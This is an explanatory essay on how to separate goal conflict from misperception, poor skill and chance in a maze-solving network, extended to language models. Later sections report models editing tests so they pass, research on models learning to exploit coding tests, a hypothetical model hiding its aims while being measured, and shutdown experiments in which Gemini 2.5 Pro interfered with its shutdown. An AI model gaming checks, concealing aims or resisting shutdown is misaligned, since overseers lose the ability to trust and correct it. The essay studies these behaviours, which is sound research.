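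This approach would sort the runs in which the mouse misses the cheese by likely cause. If the probe's output gives the wrong location for the cheese or shows no cheese, misperception is the likely cause. If the location is right but the planned route to the cheese hits a wall, the mouse is navigating badly. If both are right and the mouse still goes to the corner, goal conflict becomes much more plausible. Nobody has published such a breakdown for the maze network. The nearest result is in *Exploring shard like behavior*, where a classifier could detect whether cheese was present from nearly every layer.

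However, a network may contain information that it does not use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks that solve puzzles by updating an internal state over many steps. Linear probes could read many facts about the puzzles from that state. But when the researchers removed the activation directions that the probes relied on, performance on mazes and Sudoku changed little, about as much as when they removed random directions. The networks therefore did not seem to depend on the directions the probes used.

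Even a good internal model may fail to affect the outcome. Pereira and Zuidema found in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) that language models can form an accurate model of a situation and then fail to maintain it as they reason. Restoring the earlier activations partly recovered their performance. In the mouse's network, the location of the cheese could similarly fade between the early and late layers.

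Probes are therefore more convincing when combined with an intervention, as in the replacement experiment on the maze network. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) replaced a language model's internal estimate of the hidden state behind a sequence. The model's predictions shifted towards those that the inserted estimate implied, while a random estimate did not shift them towards the same target. The same control would be worth running on the mouse, to check that an inserted cheese location does more than disturb the network.

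Interventions can also work best at a different layer from the one where probes are most accurate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its probes predicted how the agent and the boxes would later move, and adding the probes' directions to the activations steered the agent onto different routes. In one agent, these interventions were very successful at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later ones. An experimenter who looked for the mouse's goal only in the layer where a probe reads it best could therefore miss the layer where it most influences behavior. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also combines probes with interventions.

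Reading a goal directly is harder than reading a location, but some evidence suggests it is possible. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network to predict recorded behaviour in a grid world where agents visit a series of subgoals. The recordings did not state the subgoals, but linear probes could recover the current one from activations deep in the network. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured how well language models learn to recognize and exploit the gap between passing a coding test and solving the task. Their measure predicted when a model would start to cheat and how badly, even while the model still rarely cheated.

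A probe trained on the network's activations at the decision square could predict whether the mouse will end at the cheese or the corner without detecting the mouse's current goal. A few distances in the maze already predict where the run ends fairly well, so the probe might only be reading how far away the cheese is. It would be evidence of a goal only if it also predicted the mouse's choice in mazes where those distances are the same, and if changing the activations it reads changed the choice.

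## Comparing the explanations on the same data

Evidence favours one explanation of the mouse's behaviour over another if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, measures how strongly the evidence favours the first. Langosco and colleagues based their formal test of goal-directedness on a ratio of this kind, taken from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018). As they ran it, the test can't show why the same mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

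### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as an agent, which picks moves that serve a goal, with describing it as a device, which reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. In their gridworld, a device's move depends only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. A rule such as "turn right at a wall" makes a device follow walls indefinitely, although it has no goal.

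An experimenter doesn't know in advance which goal an agent would have or which rule a device would follow, so the test averages over all of them. For a path τ,

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) η<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ | *d*) η<sub>dev</sub>(*d*).

*R* runs over the possible goals, *d* runs over the possible devices, and the weights η are the plausibility of each one before the experiment. If agents and devices are equally plausible before the experiment, the probability that the path came from an agent is *p*<sub>agt</sub>/(*p*<sub>agt</sub> + *p*<sub>dev</sub>).

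Agents make mistakes, so the test gives them an error rate ε. At each step, the agent takes a best move for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the test averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose that one of the four moves is best at each step, and that a path contains *m* best moves and *n* others. Then

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ | *R*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> (ε/3)<sup>*n*</sup> dε = *m*! *n*! / (3<sup>*n*</sup> (*m* + *n* + 1)!).

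A ten-step path without mistakes has a probability of 1/11, and one with a single mistake has a probability of 1/330. If all four moves were equally likely at every step, any particular ten-step path would have a probability of about one in a million. A path with a few mistakes can therefore still be much more probable under an explanation that allows for mistakes than under random movement. Devices also have an error rate, and the test averages over it in the same way.

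Langosco and colleagues constructed four types of path in a grid of 20 by 20 squares, counting every accessible square as a possible goal. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means a more probable path:

| Path | −log *p*<sub>agt</sub> | −log *p*<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the usual target | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the target has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
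| Random moves from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The capability failure is much cruder than a wrong turn at a fork, because the agent moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the one route it memorized, which it then follows.

A system can navigate badly and still count as an agent. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a system takes 66 steps to reach a target 36 steps away, yet the test favours an agent by about 100,000 to 1, because a device would be unlikely to reach such an awkward spot at all. An agent also doesn't have to plan ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without searching through future moves, and that "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. A maze network without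 memory could count as an agent for the same reason.

Random behavior fits neither the device nor the agent description well. For a path of 100 random steps, the test assigned a probability of 0.92 to the path coming from a device. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents. A third hypothesis, that all four moves are equally likely at every step, gives 138.6. The path is about 20 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the average device, and about 240 times as probable as under the average agent. An experimenter who suspects randomness should therefore include it as a separate hypothesis.

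### Letting the goal change

None of the four constructed paths includes a change of goal. Three lead directly to one square and the other wanders. If an experimenter scored each run of a mixed-behaviour mouse separately, nearly every direct run to the cheese or the corner would count as agent behaviour. This would be true whether the mouse had conflicting goals, overlooked the cheese, chose its branch by chance or took the corner branch out of habit.

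Scoring all the runs together against one goal is misleading in a different way. Suppose the mouse makes ten runs of 20 steps each from the decision square, seven straight to the cheese and three straight to the corner. If its only goal were the cheese, all 60 steps towards the corner would be mistakes, and the negative logarithm of the record's probability would be about 191, as for a very clumsy cheese-seeker. If the mouse instead picked one of the two goals for each run, with equal probability, it would have made no mistakes, and the negative logarithm would be about 12.

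The original test can allow for changes of goal within a run by using a switching prior, under which the agent keeps its current goal at step *t* with probability *t*/(*t* + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. Langosco and colleagues state that they did not use this prior. Allowing switches reversed the result when Orseau and colleagues tested a system that heads for one coloured balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The negative logarithm of the probability of this behaviour was 92.1 for agents with a fixed goal, 64.5 for devices and 30.3 for agents that can switch. The odds were therefore about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent, but would have been about a trillion to one in favour of a device if the test had not allowed switching.

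Each switch of goals lowers the probability of the path, which keeps the test from attributing every odd move to a new goal. With two possible goals, a switch to a particular one at step 20 multiplies the probability of the path by about 1/42. A switch makes up for this reduction only if it explains several moves that would otherwise be mistakes.

The switching version also updates the probability of each goal after every step. For the mouse, the cheese and the corner would stay equally likely until the decision square, because both goals require the same moves until then. If the mouse entered the cheese branch and then turned back, the probabilities would show roughly where its apparent goal changed. Such reversals matter for shard theory, which holds that the mouse's position can change the balance between its drives.

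But an apparent change of goal can have several causes. A mouse that loses sight of the cheese halfway down a passage and turns towards the corner would produce the same probabilities as one whose drives had shifted. To separate conflict from chance, the experimenter could model the choice of goal as depending on features of the maze, such as the distance to the cheese. But misperception may depend on the same features, so even this model would not distinguish it from conflict.

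Langosco and colleagues add that useful prior weights over goals are generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

### Goal, belief and skill

A mouse's route depends on what it pursues, what it believes is in the maze and how well it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does little to separate these factors. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits an observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

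Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. The mouse's record is therefore compatible with a love of cheese, a love of the corner or complete indifference. In another planner-reward pair, the mouse is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever move it actually makes and 0 for all others. And if (*p*, *R*) fits, so does (−*p*, −*R*), in which the mouse hates what it seemed to like but still seeks it because its planner is reversed too.

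Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows the complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't solve it either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. The absurd pairs contain the policy and a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The program for the reversed pair is hardly longer than the program for the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

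They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the absurd ones. This argument relies on how intricate human irrationality is, so it may be weaker for a mouse in a maze, though the reversed pair is still a problem there.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward function that can't be inferred from behaviour. Controls in maze experiments rely on such assumptions. For example, comparing cheese near the corner with cheese equally far away in another direction assumes that the mouse follows passages equally well in both directions. If its skill could vary arbitrarily with the position of the cheese, no record of how its runs ended could distinguish poor navigation from goal conflict.

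Assumptions about how an agent improves can also help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to infer the reward function of an agent that acts badly at first because it is still learning. The paper proves guarantees for some methods under two models of how the agent learns, and shows that other guarantees are impossible. The finished maze network no longer learns, so an experimenter would have to use snapshots from its training. But during training, the cheese and the corner seldom called for very different routes.

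### Goals that a set of mazes cannot separate

More mazes do help if the observer can assume that the agent acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why an observer may fail to identify such an agent's reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises when the candidate reward functions have the same best policy in every environment, for example because one doubles every reward in the other or adds the same amount to each. It then hardly matters which one the observer picks. A reward function that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, so no experiment can exclude it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the candidates would favour different behaviour in some environments, but the same behaviour is optimal for both in the environments tried so far.

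They illustrate the second case with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or also a square *y* on some of those routes. Adding walls reveals that *y* is rewarding too. Another maze shows that the agent prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* at least 11. With the discount factor of 0.8 from their simulations, *y* must then be worth more than 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 per cent, of *x*. This agent sometimes ends up at *x* and sometimes at *y*, and a few well-chosen mazes can be used to measure how it weighs them.

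Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment needs few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of squares, halving the number of candidates each time, to find the most and least rewarding squares. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining square and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. An experimenter who can only build walls cannot offer such gambles and has to choose mazes carefully. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the highest reward was 10, the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for some square.

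The assumption of optimality is a serious limitation for the mouse because it leads the method to treat every failure of perception or navigation as a preference. For example, if the network fails to detect cheese in the lower right, the method will estimate that cheese there is worth less to the mouse than the corner.

Training has a similar ambiguity, as Langosco and colleagues note, because an agent may meet the situations that distinguish two goals only after training has ended. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly but includes a lemma that applies to goals in general. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, *U* and *Ũ*, if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Suppose that in some new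 situation, every policy that is best for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*. A training method that does not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others may then produce one that pursues *Ũ* in the new situation.

The lemma applies to mixed goals too. The mixed-behaviour network was trained on mazes with cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right, which was enough to distinguish the cheese from the corner square. But "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese if it is in the top-right region, and otherwise go to the corner" are equivalent in all of those mazes, so the training data did not favour the first goal over the second. The second goal does not exactly describe the real mouse, which also fetches some cheese outside the region.

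The result shows only that such an agent is possible. Real training methods favor some agents over others, and the networks trained with cheese only in the corner square consistently learned to go there. The lemma also can't show what caused a mixed record, because Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for agents that act optimally for some objective in the new situations, which excludes poor navigation.

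### Estimating beliefs and goals together

Instead of assuming that an agent is optimal, an observer can estimate its goals, beliefs and weaknesses at the same time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for simulated people who walk through a small grid to find a place to eat. Their model describes a person by a set of properties θ: how much the person values each restaurant, which restaurants the person believes are open, how strongly a nearby temptation outweighs a later benefit, and how random the person's choices are. Bayes' rule then gives

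*P*(θ | actions) ∝ *P*(actions | θ) *P*(θ).

In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. The person may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or may have wanted the café all along and avoided the shorter route because it passes a tempting doughnut shop. Someone choosing steps very randomly might also have ended up at the café. The model gives each of these three explanations a probability.

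In another example, the person chooses the doughnut shop twice and the café once over three trips. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the *café*, since someone prone to temptation may give in whenever the route passes close to the doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent agreed. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depends on the starting assumptions, and it rose when Evans and colleagues made very random behaviour less plausible. They checked the model against human judgement, so the agreement shows that its inferences are similar to people's, but not that they are correct.

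The same method could estimate both the mouse's goals and its ability to detect cheese, but the conflict mazes alone would not determine both. Let *d* be the probability that the mouse detects the cheese and *q* the probability that it chooses the cheese over the corner once it has detected it. If it otherwise goes to the corner, it gets the cheese with probability *dq*. If it gets the cheese in 60 per cent of runs, that fits *d* = 1 and *q* = 0.6 (pure conflict), *d* = 0.6 and *q* = 1 (pure misperception), or *d* and *q* both at about 0.77. More runs in the same mazes would make the estimate of *dq* more precise but would not separate *d* from *q*. A control can separate them by changing only one of the two.

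### A worked example with three controls

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that a mouse gets the cheese in 60 per cent of conflict levels, where the cheese and the corner lie down different branches. The experimenter writes down in advance what success rate each explanation predicts there and in three control conditions:

| Condition | Goal conflict | Failed navigation | Randomness | Misperception |
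|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict levels | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cheese at matched distance on the way to the corner | 95% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Conflict levels, likeliest action always taken | 60% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Conflict levels, cheese made plainly visible | 60% | 60% | 60% | 95% |

In the matched-distance condition, the route is the same for both goals, so a mouse that overlooks the cheese runs into it anyway. A mouse that loses its way or makes random errors does no better than in the conflict levels, because the route is just as long. The other two controls remove chance and poor visibility from the conflict levels.

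The experimenter runs the mouse once in each of 20 different mazes per control. It gets the cheese 19 times at matched distance, 12 times when it always takes the likeliest action, and 13 times when the cheese is plainly visible. If an explanation predicts a success rate *p*, the probability of *k* successes is

C(20, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>20−*k*</sup>,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 20. The table of predictions contains only two rates, so six probabilities are enough:

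| Control | Successes | Probability if *p* = 0.95 | Probability if *p* = 0.60 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched distance | 19 | 0.377 | 0.00049 | 770 to 1 for 95% |
| Likeliest action | 12 | 0.0000027 | 0.180 | 68,000 to 1 for 60% |
| Visible cheese | 13 | 0.000031 | 0.166 | 5,300 to 1 for 60% |

The likelihood of an explanation is the product of the probabilities it gives to the three results. For goal conflict, this is 0.377 × 0.180 × 0.166, or about 0.011. The results are 770 times as probable under goal conflict as under failed navigation, 5,300 times as probable as under misperception and about 52 million times as probable as under randomness. If all four explanations were equally plausible at the start, goal conflict now has a probability of 99.85 per cent. If the experimenter had initially thought failed navigation ten times as plausible as goal conflict, the odds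 would still be 77 to 1 in favour of goal conflict over failed navigation.

The conflict levels don't affect this verdict, because all four explanations predict 60 per cent there. Any result multiplies their likelihoods by the same number, so more runs in those levels would not change the odds between them.

Goal conflict and failed navigation make different predictions only when distance is matched, and goal conflict and misperception do so only when the cheese is plainly visible. Each of these comparisons therefore depends on a single control. The randomness explanation fails two of the three controls.

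### Mixed causes and impure controls

If a lost mouse falls back on its habit of heading up and to the right, it will still collect cheese on the way to the corner. The failed-navigation explanation then also predicts 95 per cent at matched distance. The 770:1 ratio drops to 1:1, and nothing else in the table separates failed navigation from goal conflict. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need another control, such as starting the mouse just beyond the decision square, on the branch that leads to the cheese.

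Making the cheese visible may only partly fix the mouse's perception. If misperception predicts a success rate of 75 per cent in that condition instead of 95, 13 successes favour goal conflict over misperception by only about 1.5 to 1. Goal conflict could also predict an improvement, since cheese that is easier to see may attract the mouse more strongly.

A mouse without memory can get stuck if it always takes the likeliest action. Suppose randomness is the real cause, but this rule leaves the mouse stuck in 30 per cent of mazes. Its success rate would then be 0.7 × 95, or 66.5 per cent, and 12 successes out of 20 would count against randomness by only 1.2 to 1 instead of 68,000 to 1. The matched-distance result would still count against randomness, because random errors should have spoiled that route too.

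The table also assumes that only one explanation is true. But a mouse might miss some cheese because of the corner and some because it gets lost. Suppose such a mouse should succeed in 80 per cent of the matched-distance mazes. If it succeeds in 19 of 20, pure conflict is only about 6.5 times as likely as this mixture. If it succeeds in 16, the mixture is about 16 times as likely as pure conflict and 6 times as likely as pure failed navigation. An experimenter who considered only the pure explanations would then favour failed navigation over pure conflict by 2.6 to 1 and miss the mixture, which explains the result better than either.

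Exact predictions also exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Few experimenters could predict that a lost mouse will succeed in exactly 60 per cent of mazes. Suppose the experimenter instead averages over all success rates from 0 to 100 per cent for failed navigation, as Orseau and colleagues do with the error rate. The probability of 19 successes is then 1/21, and the ratio in favour of goal conflict falls from 770 to about 8. This average probably favours failed navigation too much, but a reasonable ratio would still be well below 770.

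Multiplying the three likelihoods also requires the results to be independent. If the experimenter reuses the same 20 mazes for several controls, an unusually easy set will affect all of them, and the product will overstate the evidence. Using new mazes for each control avoids this. Alternatively, the experimenter can compare each maze with its altered version and count how many outcomes change.

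An experimenter could replace the invented percentages with measured ones by testing mice with known faults. One mouse could be a network trained on cheese placed anywhere, then run through all three controls with the cheese erased from part of its input image. Another could be rewarded at both the cheese and the corner, in amounts that make it weigh one against the other. Their success rates would show what to expect from misperception and goal conflict in each condition, at least for the kinds of fault the experimenter built in.

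## The same question in language models

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to fix a bug without changing the tests that check the code. In some runs the model fixes the bug, and in others it edits the tests so that they pass. The four explanations of the mouse's mixed behaviour also apply here. The model may be unable to find the fix and end up editing the tests instead. It chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a set of probabilities, so an unlucky draw may have led it to edit the tests in some runs. It may have misread the instruction, perhaps taking "the tests" to mean only one of several test files. Or training may have rewarded passing tests so often that this goal now competes with following the programmer's instructions.

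The analogy is weak in some respects. An experimenter studying the mouse could start with two candidate goals, the cheese and the corner. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whose training may have rewarded brevity, speed, agreeableness and much else. The model's behaviour also depends on wording. Rephrasing the request may change what the task is, how well the model understands it and how much weight the instruction carries, all at once.

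Chance also affects language models differently. The mouse's network has no memory, but a language model takes in everything it has already written during a run. If it happens to write early on that the tests look wrong, that sentence influences all the later ones, so two runs of the same prompt can end differently even though both look purposeful. The probability of the final action captures little of this variation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that once a model has finished reasoning, the probability of its chosen move is close to 1, and therefore estimates the model's policy from repeated runs.

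### A language model in a maze

The same study tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a setting much like the mouse's. The model received a grid drawn in text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to full mazes. For each combination of size and layout, the model did 10 runs in each of 10 grids. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger or gained more walls, so limited ability accounts for some of the model's errors.

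The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so there was no sign of a directional habit like the mouse's tendency to go to the top right.

However, the model did respond to a key it didn't need. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75 per cent brought it closer to the key, though some would have done so by accident. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the paths would do so in about half.

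Inability is a poor explanation for the detours in the grids without a door, because the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs. The model may have learned a tendency to collect keys, or it may have assumed that it needed the key because the prompt explained what keys and doors do. An experimenter could test for this assumption by stating in the prompt that the grid has no door and the key has no use.

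### Measuring the skills separately

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a control for inability into their measure. They tested each skill that a task requires, predicted how well a model would do the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared this prediction with its actual performance. Their goal-directedness score is

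GD = (E[*R*<sub>model</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>]) / (E[*R*<sub>skills</sub>] − E[*R*<sub>random</sub>]),

where E[*R*] is the average return of the model, of an agent that acts at random, or of an agent that makes full use of the model's measured skills. A score of 1 means that the model used its skills fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The tasks involve three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In Information Gathering, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of four readings by about 0.4.

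In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues added the errors from this test to the true heights in the tower task, and simulated which two blocks a model with such errors would choose. With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose the simulation predicts 17.2 centimetres for a model, but its real towers average 16.1. The real towers are 1.1 centimetres taller than the random average, while the simulation predicted a gain of 2.2, so the model's score is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5.

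The other three tasks require the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In Cognitive Effort, it is given the heights and only has to name an arrangement. In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while random actions replace its chosen ones 20 per cent of the time and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts it. The Combined task adds the noisy measurements. Separate tests cover listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best one and building it.

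Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not use their skills fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short in Information Gathering and the Combined task, but within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower, so it probably had not misunderstood the task.

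The comparison also shows when poor results reflect limited skill. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly on it because they built towers about as well in the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect in the separate test but no better than the other models at the full task.

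This method corresponds to testing the mouse's navigation where both goals require the same route, or to starting the mouse just beyond the decision square. Each of these controls measures a skill outside the situation in which the agent fails to use it. The language-model version also uses the measured skills to predict performance on the full task. It accounts for some of the effects of chance, because the models sampled their tokens at random in the separate tests too.

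The prediction assumes that the model knows how to combine its skills. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always did, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Another possible cause of the shortfall is that models perform worse in long conversations. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than in the full task, with exceptions mainly for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall.

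Encouragement in the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results in Information Gathering, though not to the predicted level, and telling the model that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The score leaves out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. These runs could be informative, like the mouse's "neither" runs.

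Everitt and colleagues' test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score can show that a model underuses its skills but cannot identify a competing goal. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) contrasted an AI system that consistently pursues the wrong goal with one that is a "hot mess", meaning that it pursues no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

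error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of error:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

with both sums taken over all the questions in a set. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time. The measure is a fraction, so it can rise while the model makes fewer errors overall.

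The calculation is simplest for a programming task in which the model's code passes a test with probability *p*. The error is 1 − *p*, the bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence for that test is *p*. The mouse that gets the cheese with probability 0.7 in every maze would score 0.7, and the all-or-nothing mouse would score 0.

The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used SWE-bench, where models had to fix real software problems, and Model-Written Evals, which contains questions about matters such as being shut down. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, most of them frontier models in summer 2025, and each answered each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the main measure compares the probabilities the model gives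 to the options, and other ways of calculating the split gave similar trends.

Hägele and colleagues show most of their results as trends in plots:

| What changed | Where | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that took more reasoning or more actions | All tasks | Rose |
| Longer-than-median runs on the same question | GPQA, SWE-bench | Rose substantially |
| Larger reasoning budget | GPQA | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
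| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | MMLU | Fell |
| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | MMLU | Rose, but with much noise |
| Averaging several answers | GPQA, o4-mini | Fell |

Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, so the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The two groups had similar accuracy, but the longer runs were much less consistent. In the averaging experiment, they collected 320 answers per question and combined up to 32 at a time. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers combined, as expected in theory.

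They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. In the larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They think AI is less likely to consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it for. They therefore consider research on badly specified training goals, which a capable model could still pursue consistently, relatively more important.

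### What high and low variance leave open

As with the mouse, high variance does not rule out competing goals. Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers in almost every sample. They chose to show this question because it was one of the most variable cases. The model may have no settled tendency, or it may have two closely balanced ones.

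Goals that shift with context can also count as variance. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples and sampled three times. A model that reliably changed its answer with the examples would therefore look inconsistent, even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers separately counted how often answers changed between prompts and between repeated samples. Dividing the variance in the same way would help separate the effects of context from chance.

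Low variance may reflect a consistent mistake, as when a mouse never detects cheese in the lower right. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, made a similar objection to the experiment with small networks, arguing that the smallest ones had a large bias because they could not follow the procedure, which is not evidence of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the measure, replied that he found the distinction confusing, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. It can, but someone who has to fix the behaviour still needs to know its cause.

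RobertM also objected that a model can have high error-incoherence just because its bias is extremely small, so a high score is little evidence of whether the model is safe. Sohl-Dickstein thought such a model would still be less worrying, because any unwanted goal would probably differ from run to run. They also disagreed about a model that hides its aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein said its failures would count as bias because the model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. RobertM thought the model could appear harmless while researchers were measuring it. Both can be right, because the measure covers only the situations in the test. Similarly, a mouse tested only with cheese in the corner would show no bias towards the corner.

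A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that randomness can be part of a good strategy. In many games, the best player varies its moves unpredictably, so its losses would look inconsistent even though its goal never changed.

How model size affects error-incoherence is disputed. RobertM argued that it stayed the same or fell as models grew in most experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that it rose clearly with size in two of the three main settings. But one of those settings used the small imitation networks, and the other was a survey in which people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The evidence for language models is mixed, and Sohl-Dickstein himself called the overall relationship complex.

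The link with reasoning length is stronger but has more than one possible explanation. Another commenter called the link trivial, because harder tasks cause more random mistakes. But more random mistakes can raise or lower the measure, depending on how many there are. Suppose a model always fails 5 per cent of its tests and always passes the rest, so that its error-incoherence is 0. If harder tasks reduce its pass rate on the tests it used to pass to 90 per cent, the measure rises to 0.59, but if they reduce it to 30 per cent, the measure rises only to 0.28.

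Comparing long and short runs on the same question controls for difficulty, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the scatter in answers could still come from the question rather than from the model losing track of its goal. A long chain of reasoning may be able to support more of the possible answers than a short one.

After the criticism, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing term and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise one. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy parts of the blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper.

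### Clarifying the instruction

A language model can misperceive its situation by misreading an instruction. Clarifying the wording is then like making the cheese easier to see. Shutdown experiments offer a test of this. In these experiments, models sometimes interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task. An observer could take this as a sign that the models had a goal of self-preservation.

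In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in a test environment introduced by Palisade Research. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

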